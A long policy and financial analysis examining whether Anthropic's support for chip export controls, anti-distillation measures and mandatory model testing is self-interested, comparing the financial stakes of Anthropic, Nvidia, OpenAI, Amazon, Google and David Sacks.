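His other two requests would also affect competitors. In June 2026 Anthropic had written to the Senate accusing Alibaba of "the largest known distillation attack" against it, according to Quartz (2026). The Next Web notes that the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Action against distillation would therefore hurt the companies whose cheap models threaten Anthropic's prices. It also has a real security purpose, since distillation partly makes up for a shortage of chips. Critics quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reply that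 distillation is a normal part of AI development. They also find the complaint awkward from a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Anthropic may be hypocritical, but that doesn't affect whether distillation weakens the chip controls.

Mandatory testing would bind Anthropic as well, and under its own June proposal the government could block an Anthropic model that failed. The burden might still fall more heavily on open-weight developers, because a model that anyone can alter would be less likely to pass if testers check whether outsiders can remove its safeguards. The rule would also be hard to enforce abroad. Washington cannot compel Moonshot to submit a model for testing, and if Moonshot refused, the obvious remedy would be to forbid American companies to host the model, which for that model would be the ban Amodei opposes. He would presumably answer that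 the rule would cover only the most capable models and that any of them could pass. He does say that whether open models carry more risk should be settled by testing rather than decided in advance.

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, wrote that he had "subtly undermined" the letter by turning attention to chips, distillation and testing. But he disagreed with it openly. He accepted that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control, but he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave biology as a counterexample, since a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years. Officials who want to restrict open models can quote him, so Forlini may be right about the effect even if he didn't intend it.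 She was just as sceptical of the signatories. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Replit, a software company that signed, builds its products on other companies' models and would like them to be cheaper.

Before the post appeared, The Next Web made a sharper objection by comparing the letter with Anthropic's complaint in June. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic protested that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability. By that reasoning, the restriction punished law-abiding customers and achieved nothing. Huang makes a similar argument about American chips, which he thinks China can replace with its own. Amodei can consistently object to the June order and support chip controls if American chips are much harder to replace than Fable was. He believes they are, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he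 put China several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity.

### The age of the position

Amodei had argued for stronger chip controls weeks before DeepSeek's R1 model drew wide attention to Chinese competition in January 2025. When R1 appeared, he wrote that the controls mattered more than ever and were "not a way to duck the competition". He already wanted to ban the H20, which Nvidia could then sell freely to China. Anthropic made the same request in its March 2025 advice to the White House, a month before the government acted (Fortune, 2025).

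In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear. Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips" was a greater threat to America's lead than state AI laws. He added that Anthropic had given up revenue when it stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies. In January 2026, as the administration moved to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, he told an interviewer at Davos that the idea was "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He used the same comparison that month in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In June 2026 he endorsed the MATCH and AI OVERWATCH bills in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

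This record shows that he already held his position on chips before Kimi K3. The July post goes further and says that he and Anthropic have "consistently advocated" all three measures, but this claim is less convincing for the other two. In his January 2025 essay he took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models, and in June 2026 he presented mandatory testing as a step beyond the transparency laws that Anthropic had supported in 2025. He explains, reasonably, that the risks had become clearer by then. Even so, of the three measures, these newer two would most directly affect open-weight competitors.

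The consistency of Anthropic's advice is also weaker evidence of motive than it looks, because the company sold closed models throughout this period and its commercial interest did not change. The record would count for more if Anthropic had kept its position while its interests changed.

### Agreement in both parties

Amodei rarely presents the case for chip controls as Anthropic's alone. In October 2025 he aligned himself with the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley. In the July post he cites Vice President JD Vance, who warned in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. In its 2025 filing on the AI Diffusion Rule, Anthropic credits the first Trump administration with the original restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. Those restrictions predate Anthropic's first product. The Biden administration went much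 further, and the three bills now before Congress have support from both parties. Axios reports that two conservative groups, Heritage Action and American Compass, also support the bills.

So Anthropic did not create the case for controls, and many of its allies have no models to sell. But Amodei makes the agreement sound broader than it is. Vance's warning was about how dictatorships use AI, and someone can share that worry and still think chip sales do more good than harm. The Trump administration has taken both sides. In July 2025 the White House called for denying advanced compute to America's adversaries in its AI Action Plan, and let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. David Feith describes the reversal in June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative research organisation.

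### "The most outrageous lie"

Huang made a more personal accusation in June 2025, when he told reporters in Paris that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it", with "they" meaning Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). On a podcast the next month, Amodei called the idea that he wanted to control the industry "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). He denied ever saying anything like it and said he wanted companies to compete to build the safest systems. Nvidia responded by accusing him of lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source".

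Huang was describing what he thought Amodei believed and did not quote him. Amodei has supported some rules that someone seeking a monopoly would be unlikely to choose. The California AI law that Anthropic backed in 2025 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic says it proposed an early version of that exemption.

In August 2026 Amodei returned to the subject in a long social media post, summarised in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026). He said that Anthropic had favoured policies that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, but blamed the technology rather than regulation, saying that the best models go to whoever has the most resources. He argued that open weights only shift power to whoever has the most compute. This is a fair answer to people who say that open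 models alone will spread power widely. It is a weaker defence of chip controls, because if power depends on compute, a rule about who may buy chips helps determine who has power, and that rule favours Anthropic.

### What the other developers say

The other large American developers have not argued for chip controls as Anthropic has, though the charge often refers to "the labs". Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025), its March advice to the White House, asked for "balanced" controls. It supported the security goals and wanted more resources to fight smuggling. But Google, one of the largest American cloud companies, objected that the AI Diffusion Rule placed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers".

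Microsoft, which also has a large cloud business, emphasizes exports. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the winner of the race with China would be the country "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world", according to The Standard's *AI execs say US must increase exports improve infrastructure to beat China*. That supports selling to third countries but leaves open what to sell China. Meta signed the July letter, which commits it to defending open weights but not to any position on chip exports.

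OpenAI is the closest comparison, because it too makes its money mainly by selling access to closed models. In March 2025 it proposed an export strategy with a "commercial growth lens" that would promote American AI abroad. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI's filing called for controls that would not only restrict China's access but also ensure that America was "winning diffusion". OpenAI also suggested a global ban on Huawei's chips and on Chinese models that "violate user privacy", according to Fortune's comparison of the companies' proposals. This was closer to a ban on competitors' products than anything in Amodei's July post. Yet in July 2026 OpenAI signed the letter against restricting open weights, and its president, Greg Brockman, told Forlini and other journalists that "having more models is a good thing".

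OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked about the chip controls in August 2025 and replied, "My instinct is that doesn't work," according to OODA Loop, a security news site. He thought China might build its own factories or find other workarounds. In May 2026 another OpenAI executive, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

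By September the trade association that includes Google and OpenAI was describing opposition to the three chip bills as the "broad consensus position" of its members, and Anthropic left over it. If selling closed models were enough to make a company campaign for chip controls, OpenAI should be campaigning for them too. That it isn't does not rule out self-interest on Anthropic's part, since OpenAI may have other interests that outweigh any gain from the controls. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may be worried about the government deciding which models companies can offer.

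## Who gains and who loses money from the controls

Chip export controls can raise a lab's profits by weakening its Chinese competitors and leaving more chips for American buyers. But campaigning for the controls can cost a lab money if it angers Nvidia or the government, or if officials decide to control exports of AI models too. Most of the evidence on the size of these effects concerns Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances in October 2026 to sell shares to the public.

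### Anthropic's accounts

An American company that wants to list its shares files a Form S-1, which describes its finances and risks. Investors can sue if the company leaves out a serious risk, so its lawyers tend to include remote ones too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found that risks fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing. If a risk is listed there, Anthropic thinks it could cost the company money, but the listing gives little idea of how much.

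An amendment on 2 November added figures for the third quarter of 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic took in $16.96 billion that quarter, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, it would take in about $68 billion a year. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. It has also signed contracts and leases that run over about two decades and are worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

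Anthropic has more freedom than most companies to give up profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. But the founders, employees and investors own shares that are worth more if Anthropic earns more. Members of the public have owned shares too since 19 November, when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

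### Chinese models in American companies

Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost roughly 40% less than the American models it beat in July 2026. Anthropic had raised its top price a month earlier. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*, Fable 5 costs $10 per million tokens (words or parts of words) that a customer sends and $50 per million that the model writes, twice the price of Opus 4.8. An Anthropic executive told CNBC that Fable 5 needs fewer attempts to finish a job, which would make it cheaper per task than those prices suggest. She relied on evidence that Anthropic had collected from early customers.

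Some customers were already complaining. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant described a client who had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, who runs Mill, which makes kitchen food recyclers, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". He thought some open models were just as good.

The fullest account of that switching comes from a congressional investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, both chaired by Republicans. The committees reported on 20 November 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy. They found that businesses chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. They concluded that no American developer offered an open-weight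 model that could compete on price and performance.

Airbnb and DoorDash had used Chinese AI models without paying any Chinese developer. Airbnb told the investigators that a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. A second customised version summarises around 250,000 support cases and calls. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run.

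Anysphere is a more worrying case for Anthropic. It makes Cursor, a popular programming tool, and programming is one of Anthropic's biggest markets. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on an earlier version of Moonshot's Kimi. According to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026), Composer 2 is said to match the top American models at a fraction of the cost. Cursor also offers Claude models, so Composer may be doing work that Claude would otherwise have done.

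Anthropic could be losing customers to free Chinese models even if, as Amodei said at Davos in January, it almost never loses a business contract to a Chinese model. A company that downloads Qwen for free doesn't sign a contract with Alibaba and may never ask Anthropic for a quote, so Anthropic's sales staff would have no lost deal to report. The House committees similarly said that spending figures can reveal little about the use of a free model.

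Anthropic was less relaxed a few months later. Vested Finance's *Can a Chinese Startup Tank the OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs?* quotes a May 2026 policy paper in which Anthropic said American models were only "several months ahead" and warned that Beijing was "winning in global adoption on cost". Anthropic had a reason to make the threat sound serious in a paper arguing for a policy, and Amodei had a reason to make his company sound strong at Davos.

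The accounts show no collapse in demand. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year before, according to Rijo. Its revenue still grew by about 47% in the third quarter, though much more slowly than in the second, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A person familiar with OpenAI's thinking told Vested Finance that price pressure was not among that company's ten main concerns. Cheap models may still be limiting what the labs can charge, since nobody knows how fast the labs would have grown without that competition.

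### How much of that competition the controls can stop

Chip controls can only slow the development of new versions of free models such as Qwen and Kimi, so Airbnb and other companies could keep using the versions they already run. Anthropic would therefore gain gradually, as customers who wanted a better model found that the free ones were improving more slowly.

American open-weight models could also take over the market that Chinese developers lost. The House chairmen want a national effort to build such models. If it succeeded, Anthropic would face the same pressure on its prices from developers that chip export controls do not restrict, and the controls would have relieved that pressure for only a few years.

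Distillation connects the commercial and security arguments. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns the public that copied models are unlikely to keep their safeguards and that foreign laboratories can feed them into military and surveillance systems. According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, Anthropic told investors about the same danger in its S-1, but added that competitors who copy its models could launch products at lower cost and make Claude less distinctive. The two accounts are consistent, but because Anthropic loses money when its models are copied, it would profit from stopping distillation even if its security worries were wrong.

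Chip controls might even increase the copying, because a Chinese lab that is short of chips has more reason to distill.

### More chips for American buyers

Compute may matter more to Anthropic now than competitors' prices do. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts and told investors that this cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. If the premium was 25%, a figure invented for illustration, Anthropic paid an extra $1 billion in three months, more than its whole operating loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash on hand and expects the company to need still more compute than it has contracted for.

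A lab without enough compute to serve everyone who wants its models loses little money when some customers leave for Moonshot, because others take their place. Getting more chips, however, is worth a great deal to it. Export controls would help the lab do that if Nvidia sold American buyers the chips it could no longer sell to China.

Whether that happens depends on how much spare capacity Nvidia's suppliers have. The H200 and Nvidia's newer chips use high-speed memory from the same three makers, and both need packaging from TSMC, which joins the memory to the processor. If those suppliers are working at full capacity, an H200 for Alibaba uses parts that could have gone into a chip for an American data centre. If the H200 uses older production lines with capacity to spare, Nvidia can serve both customers. Google's and Amazon's chips also need this kind of memory, so a shortage would affect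 Anthropic even where it doesn't use Nvidia's chips.

Anthropic warned in its S-1, Zhou reports, that American restrictions on chip exports had already changed how suppliers allocate chips around the world, and that further changes could affect the terms and price of compute. That warning covers both higher and lower prices. China could respond to tighter controls by withholding the rare earth metals that chip factories need, as it threatened to do in October 2025. Nvidia said in December 2025 that licensed H200 sales to China would not affect its supply to American customers, but it had an obvious reason to say so, since the government was deciding whether to permit the sales.

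### Nvidia as supplier and shareholder

A lab that campaigns against Nvidia's exports is criticising a supplier that may decide how soon the lab gets its next chips. Nvidia can sell everything it makes in a shortage, so it could serve the lab last without losing revenue.

Backing export controls doesn't seem to have harmed Anthropic's relationship with Nvidia. In November 2025, six months after Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling tall tales, the two companies announced a partnership. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists Nvidia's investment in Anthropic as up to $10 billion and Microsoft's as up to $5 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia therefore profits when Anthropic does well, and would damage its investment by withholding chips.

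Anthropic also has other suppliers. inter.capital, an investment site, describes agreements for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres running Amazon's Trainium chips and, from 2027 to 2031, about 3.5 gigawatts running Google's TPUs. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) A third agreement lets Anthropic use SpaceX's Colossus data centres, which run on Nvidia chips, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can end it with 90 days' notice. 22V Research (2026) estimates that Nvidia's share of Anthropic's chips will peak in 2027, and that chips made with Broadcom, which helps Google build the TPU, will make up more than 70% of the total by the end of the decade.

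If that estimate is right, Anthropic has the most to lose from angering Nvidia now, while it is campaigning hardest for the controls, and will have less to lose later. OpenAI, in which Nvidia has also invested, has relied more heavily on Nvidia's chips than Anthropic has. That may be one reason it has stayed out of the campaign.

By the same estimate, Nvidia has a reason besides China to dislike Anthropic's success. A small company that runs an open-weight model usually rents Nvidia chips. If it switches to Claude, a growing share of its work will run on chips from Nvidia's competitors.

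### The June order and the risk of retaliation

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that night. Blocking foreign countries would not have been enough, because export law can treat giving a foreign citizen access to technology as an export even when that person is in the United States.

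The order lasted 18 days. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced Anthropic's announcement on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls and that access would begin to return the next day. According to Zhou, Anthropic warns in the S-1 that the government could impose similar restrictions again, for longer or on more models.

The order's direct cost to Anthropic was probably modest. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, updated its whole financial model of Anthropic while the order was in force, and its central forecasts changed little. The order mainly made bad outcomes more likely, such as a later share offering or a lower valuation. When the government lifted the order, FutureSearch judged that half to three-quarters of the damage had reversed but that the precedent remained. These are one forecaster's estimates, and Anthropic completed its share offering in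 November.

The precedent also matters to other labs. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted that the valuations of both Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers worldwide adopting their most advanced models. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that a lasting restriction would be "not great news for U.S. tech firms".

A lab that argues for chip export controls makes it somewhat easier to justify restricting foreign access to its own models. If advanced chips are too dangerous to sell to China because of the models they can train, an official may reasonably ask why the finished models should be freely available abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule, which Anthropic supported, already limited exports of both chips and models, requiring licences to export the parameters of the most capable closed models. Labs could still have sold foreigners access to those models over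 the internet, the business that the June order interrupted.

Political retaliation is a separate risk, and the administration has shown it is willing to punish Anthropic. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Department of War later declared it a national security risk. Anthropic warned investors, Nolan reports, that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases. By June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers, according to Fortune (2026).

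But that quarrel was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. No public evidence connects either the February directive or the June order to the company's views on chip exports. Its position on chips did put it at odds with a president who had just decided to sell H200s to China, and a company already in trouble with the White House has less to gain from another disagreement. But many members of Congress in both parties welcome that position, and the administration has moved towards tighter controls since November, so supporting them is probably less risky politically than it was.

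### What Nvidia could earn in China

Nvidia has more direct sales at stake than any lab. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that China would be worth about $50 billion to Nvidia that year if it could offer competitive products there, and that he expected this to grow by about 50% a year. Huang was arguing for permission to sell when he gave this estimate, but Nvidia's past sales make a large figure believable. It took in about $17 billion from China in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. When the government banned H20 sales to China that April, Nvidia expected to lose around $8 billion of sales in one quarter.

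Nvidia also keeps an unusually large part of what it charges. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product, was a little over 70% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, even with the H20 write-off included. Most of the design work for a chip is finished before it goes on sale, so nearly all of the gross margin on an extra order from China becomes profit.

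Nvidia can't earn all of the $50 billion while Beijing discourages purchases and the US government takes 25% of H200 revenue. But if Huang is right that sales in China also protect Nvidia's business elsewhere, the figure understates what the company could lose in the long run.

### David Sacks's investments

Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept 708 technology investments while advising the president, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI.

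American law normally forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own investments, but the government can waive this rule if it decides that an official's financial interest is too small to affect his judgement. The White House gave Sacks two of these ethics waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. Sacks had sold many holdings before receiving the waivers, and his spokeswoman called the claim of a conflict of interest false.

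His remaining investments give him a clearer interest in the rules on models than in the rules on chips. A young software company usually pays for someone else's model, so it benefits from cheap models and a choice of suppliers. It would suffer if the government restricted Chinese open-weight models or made new ones wait for approval. Nvidia's sales of H200s to Alibaba would affect the company only indirectly, and could help or hurt it. Chinese labs with more chips might release better free models, but American companies might pay more for compute.

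Sacks stands to gain if people believe Anthropic wants regulation for selfish reasons. The size of that gain is unknown because the value of his holdings depends on hundreds of private companies whose shares rarely trade.

### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google are shareholders in Anthropic, suppliers to it, and competitors of Nvidia. Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025) describes their own AI chips as a hedge against Nvidia's dominance. Neither company relies on selling those chips in China, so a ban on chip exports costs them much less than it costs Nvidia.

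Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, and has agreed to invest up to $25 billion more. Amazon has raised the value it puts on its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion, according to AllMind. Google owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to legal filings that the New York Times obtained, though Anthropic has since issued many new shares. Google may gain more from its cloud business, on which Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion.

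As shareholders in Anthropic, Amazon and Google benefit if chip controls protect it from Chinese competitors. But they also supply its compute, and they earn more when compute is expensive, while Anthropic would like it to be cheap. If Nvidia diverted chips from China to American buyers, those chips would compete more with Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU. In that respect, Amazon and Google might be better off if Nvidia sold its chips to Alibaba.

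Both also have cloud businesses that can charge American customers for hosting Chinese open-weight models, so they earn money even when a customer chooses Kimi over Claude. But they could lose some large Chinese customers abroad under the November rule on renting.

Neither Amazon nor Google seems to direct Anthropic's policy through its shares. Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting stock, and Amazon's investment converts into non-voting shares. Investors also don't always side with Anthropic. Fortune reported that Amazon had a part in triggering the June order against Anthropic's models. Google objected to the burden that the AI Diffusion Rule placed on cloud companies, which is evidence against critics' view that Anthropic's large investors are united behind chip controls.

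### A worked example

Published figures show the size of some of these businesses, but not how much the controls change their profits. The percentages in the example below are invented, though the 70% margin is close to Nvidia's actual one. The revenue and commitments come from Anthropic's accounts, and the $50 billion figure comes from Huang.

| Effect of the controls | Invented assumption | Result |
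|---|---|---|
| Anthropic avoids a price cut | Without the controls, Chinese competition would force a 5% cut on half of its $68 billion of yearly sales | Gain of $1.7 billion a year |
| Anthropic pays less for compute | The controls take 1% off its $895 billion of commitments | Gain of about $9 billion over their life, or some $450 million a year over two decades |
| Nvidia loses sales in China | Without the controls, it would win half of a $50 billion market at a 70% margin | Loss of $17.5 billion a year |

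On these numbers, Nvidia has about eight times as much at stake each year as Anthropic. The gain would still matter to Anthropic. A price cut barely changes a company's costs, so nearly all of the $1.7 billion would come out of profit, or about $425 million a quarter. Anthropic's operating profit in its best recent quarter was $974 million.

Small changes in the assumptions can alter the comparison. If the government took its 25% of Nvidia's $25 billion in Chinese sales, Nvidia's $17.5 billion would fall to $11.25 billion. Anthropic would lose more than that, $13.6 billion a year, if it had to match Kimi K3's 40% discount on half of its sales. The controls alone probably wouldn't prevent a loss that large, because they can't remove the models that are already available. But a lab could have as much to lose from cheap open-weight models as Nvidia has to gain in China.

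The $895 billion compute figure needs the most caution because Anthropic has already signed the contracts behind it, and some probably fix the price. If chips became cheaper, Anthropic might save nothing on those contracts and benefit only on new purchases. The commitments show how sensitive its profits are to the cost of compute in general, but its actual savings would depend on the terms of each contract.

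### What would replace the assumptions

Estimating Anthropic's gain from weaker competitors requires knowing how many customers leave when a free model is only a few months behind Claude, and how far the controls widen that gap. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months, so some users would keep an old model for a while even if no successor arrived. For Nvidia, the main unknown is how many chips Beijing would let Chinese companies buy.

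How much Anthropic gains and Nvidia loses from the controls depends mainly on whether sales to China reduce American supply. If every H200 sold to China takes the place of a chip for an American buyer, the controls help Anthropic get compute, but Nvidia loses little in the short run because it can sell that chip at home instead. Its loss is only the difference in profit between the two sales, far below $17.5 billion. If Nvidia has spare capacity to supply China, it loses the whole profit on each forbidden sale, and Anthropic gains no chips.

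Anthropic's saving on compute and Nvidia's full loss therefore cannot both be as large as the table suggests, because the saving depends on the factories being full and the loss depends on their having spare capacity. Adding the two figures together would overstate how much money is in dispute.

TSMC and the memory makers know how much of their capacity could move from the H200 to other chips, but they don't publish it. The halt in H200 shipments to China in November offers a rough test. If chips soon reach American buyers faster or cost less to rent, Chinese orders were probably taking some of their supply. The result will be hard to interpret, since new data centres keep adding to demand and factories need more than a few weeks to change what they make.

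## Does the companies' conduct fit the charge?

A financial stake gives a company a possible motive, but it does not prove that the company acts on it. If Anthropic supports chip export controls to protect its profits, companies that earn money in the same way should support them too, and the controls should have few supporters outside the industry. Anthropic should also be unwilling to give up large sums for its position, and likely to change that position when its interests change. Nvidia argues for the opposite policy with sales more directly at stake, so it deserves the same scrutiny.

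### Anthropic leaves its trade association

Anthropic quit the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) in September 2026. The week before, ITI had asked the Armed Services Committees of both houses to remove the three chip bills from the defence act. It argued that the bills would hurt American dominance in global markets, and called the 18-month review period in the AI OVERWATCH Act "an eternity". Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* quotes an ITI spokesperson saying the membership was "aligned" against the bills. OpenAI and Google remained members.

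OpenAI did not back the bills, and it stayed in an association that was lobbying against them. Its choice is the more informative one because its business is closest to Anthropic's, and both companies face the same cheap Chinese competitors. If OpenAI had backed the bills too, the charge would look much stronger.

The two companies' interests differ in other ways. OpenAI earns more of its revenue from ChatGPT subscribers, few of whom would install an open-weight model themselves, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which can install one. OpenAI has also relied more on Nvidia's chips, and it is a partner in a data-centre project in Abu Dhabi that needs American export licences. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI is a weaker explanation for the difference, because Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic as well. A critic can still reasonably say that Anthropic has more to gain from the controls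 than OpenAI and less to lose.

Google also has chips and a cloud business to protect, so its opposition is weak evidence of what a company that only sold models would want. The tracking rules in the Chip Security Act would presumably cover the TPUs Google ships abroad as well as Nvidia's GPUs.

A trade association's letter may not reflect the views of any one member. American lobbying disclosures don't settle the matter, because companies must name the bills they discussed with Congress but not which side they took. Google's and OpenAI's own statements are compatible with ITI's letter, though OpenAI suggested a ban on Huawei's chips, so it did not oppose every measure that would hurt Chinese competitors.

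An earlier bill gives the charge more support. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. The Wall Street Journal reported that November that Microsoft backed it publicly, that Amazon's cloud division backed it in private talks with Senate staff, and that Anthropic supported it too. All three buy large numbers of chips, so their positions matched their business interests. Nvidia's position also matched its interests. According to The National (2025), Huang met members of the Senate Banking Committee in December 2025 and pressed them to drop a provision that would have made it harder to sell chips to China.

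Brian Phillips argues more broadly in The Ringer's *The Biggest Lie in the Jensen Huang Story* (2026) that the AI industry shapes economic stories for its own benefit, including the story of a race with China. He says the labs use the race to justify developing AI quickly despite the risks, while the industry's most important chipmaker helps China stay in it. His argument is a good reason to distrust a lab that cites China whenever someone asks it to slow down. It is less convincing about chips, because Anthropic and Nvidia have publicly contradicted each other about them for two years.

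### Supporters with no models to sell

Many supporters of chip controls have nothing to do with the AI business. If the case for controls were only a sales strategy, most supporters would be labs or people who depend on labs. Heritage Action, the lobbying arm of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, backs the three bills. So does American Compass, a conservative think tank that favours industrial policy over free trade. The Hewlett Foundation, a large charity, lists American Compass as a grantee. Heritage Action does not have to publish its donors, so outsiders cannot rule out that it receives money from the technology industry.

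Some members of Congress who support the controls are openly hostile to AI companies. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, told the hearing on 3 December that the country needed to rein in the "unlimited development" of AI. She also said she had not met any American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI, apart from people like Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his friends in the administration. Warren would gladly restrict Anthropic, so she is unlikely to be supporting the controls as a favour to it. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, rarely agrees with her, but he said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

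Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, is a more limited ally. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to America's lead, which "has to be sustained", according to ABC News. But he was not defending a ban on chip sales, and he serves in the administration that approved the H200 sales. His testimony supports the MATCH Act more clearly than it supports Anthropic's whole position.

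John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wants tighter chip controls too. In its November report, his committee also urged the government to restrict Chinese open-weight models, which would help Anthropic. But the committee also wants American open-weight models built, and those would compete with Anthropic. That combination makes sense for someone worried about China, but not for a lab seeking protection.

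Politicians have their own interests, which might make them exaggerate the danger. Being tough on China is popular in both parties, and a hearing with a famous billionaire attracts attention. But those interests don't depend on Anthropic's profits.

Researchers' independence is harder to judge. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues for stricter enforcement, and Rhodium Group's estimates suggest that tighter controls would widen the American lead. Neither sells AI models. People with ties to Anthropic have funded other research on the subject. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic in 2021 and has reportedly since moved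 that stake into a nonprofit.

These ties are a reason to check who paid for a favourable study. They don't show that the case for controls was first made to help Anthropic, because the CSET grant came two years before Anthropic existed. CSET researchers were already recommending joint controls with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking machines in January 2021, before Anthropic had a product.

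Some people without a stake, such as Milton Mueller, are on the other side, so disinterested opinion is divided. Sincere supporters can also share a cause with self-interested ones. The economist Bruce Yandle called such coalitions "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, after the American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more whiskey when the shops were shut. The support of Heritage Action and Warren shows that the case for controls persuades people who have no models to sell, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's support is sincere or self-interested.

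### The customers Anthropic turned away

Anthropic did not offer Claude inside China, but for a time a Chinese company could buy access through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore, while Anthropic was asking Nvidia to stop selling chips to Chinese companies. Continuing to do both would have been damaging for Anthropic. In September 2025 it closed this route by barring any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or other countries it does not serve, wherever the customer operates.

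An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times at the time that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In February 2026 Amodei put the figure at several hundred million. The policy is well documented, but the only source for the size of the loss is the company itself, which has published neither the calculation nor the names of the customers. Amodei also said in October 2025 that no other frontier lab had such a rule, which would have left the rejected customers free to buy from Anthropic's competitors.

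Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about $1.4 billion, or $5.7 billion at an annual rate. A yearly loss of $200 million would have been about 4% of the annual figure, and a loss of $500 million about 9%, which is more than most companies would give up for publicity.

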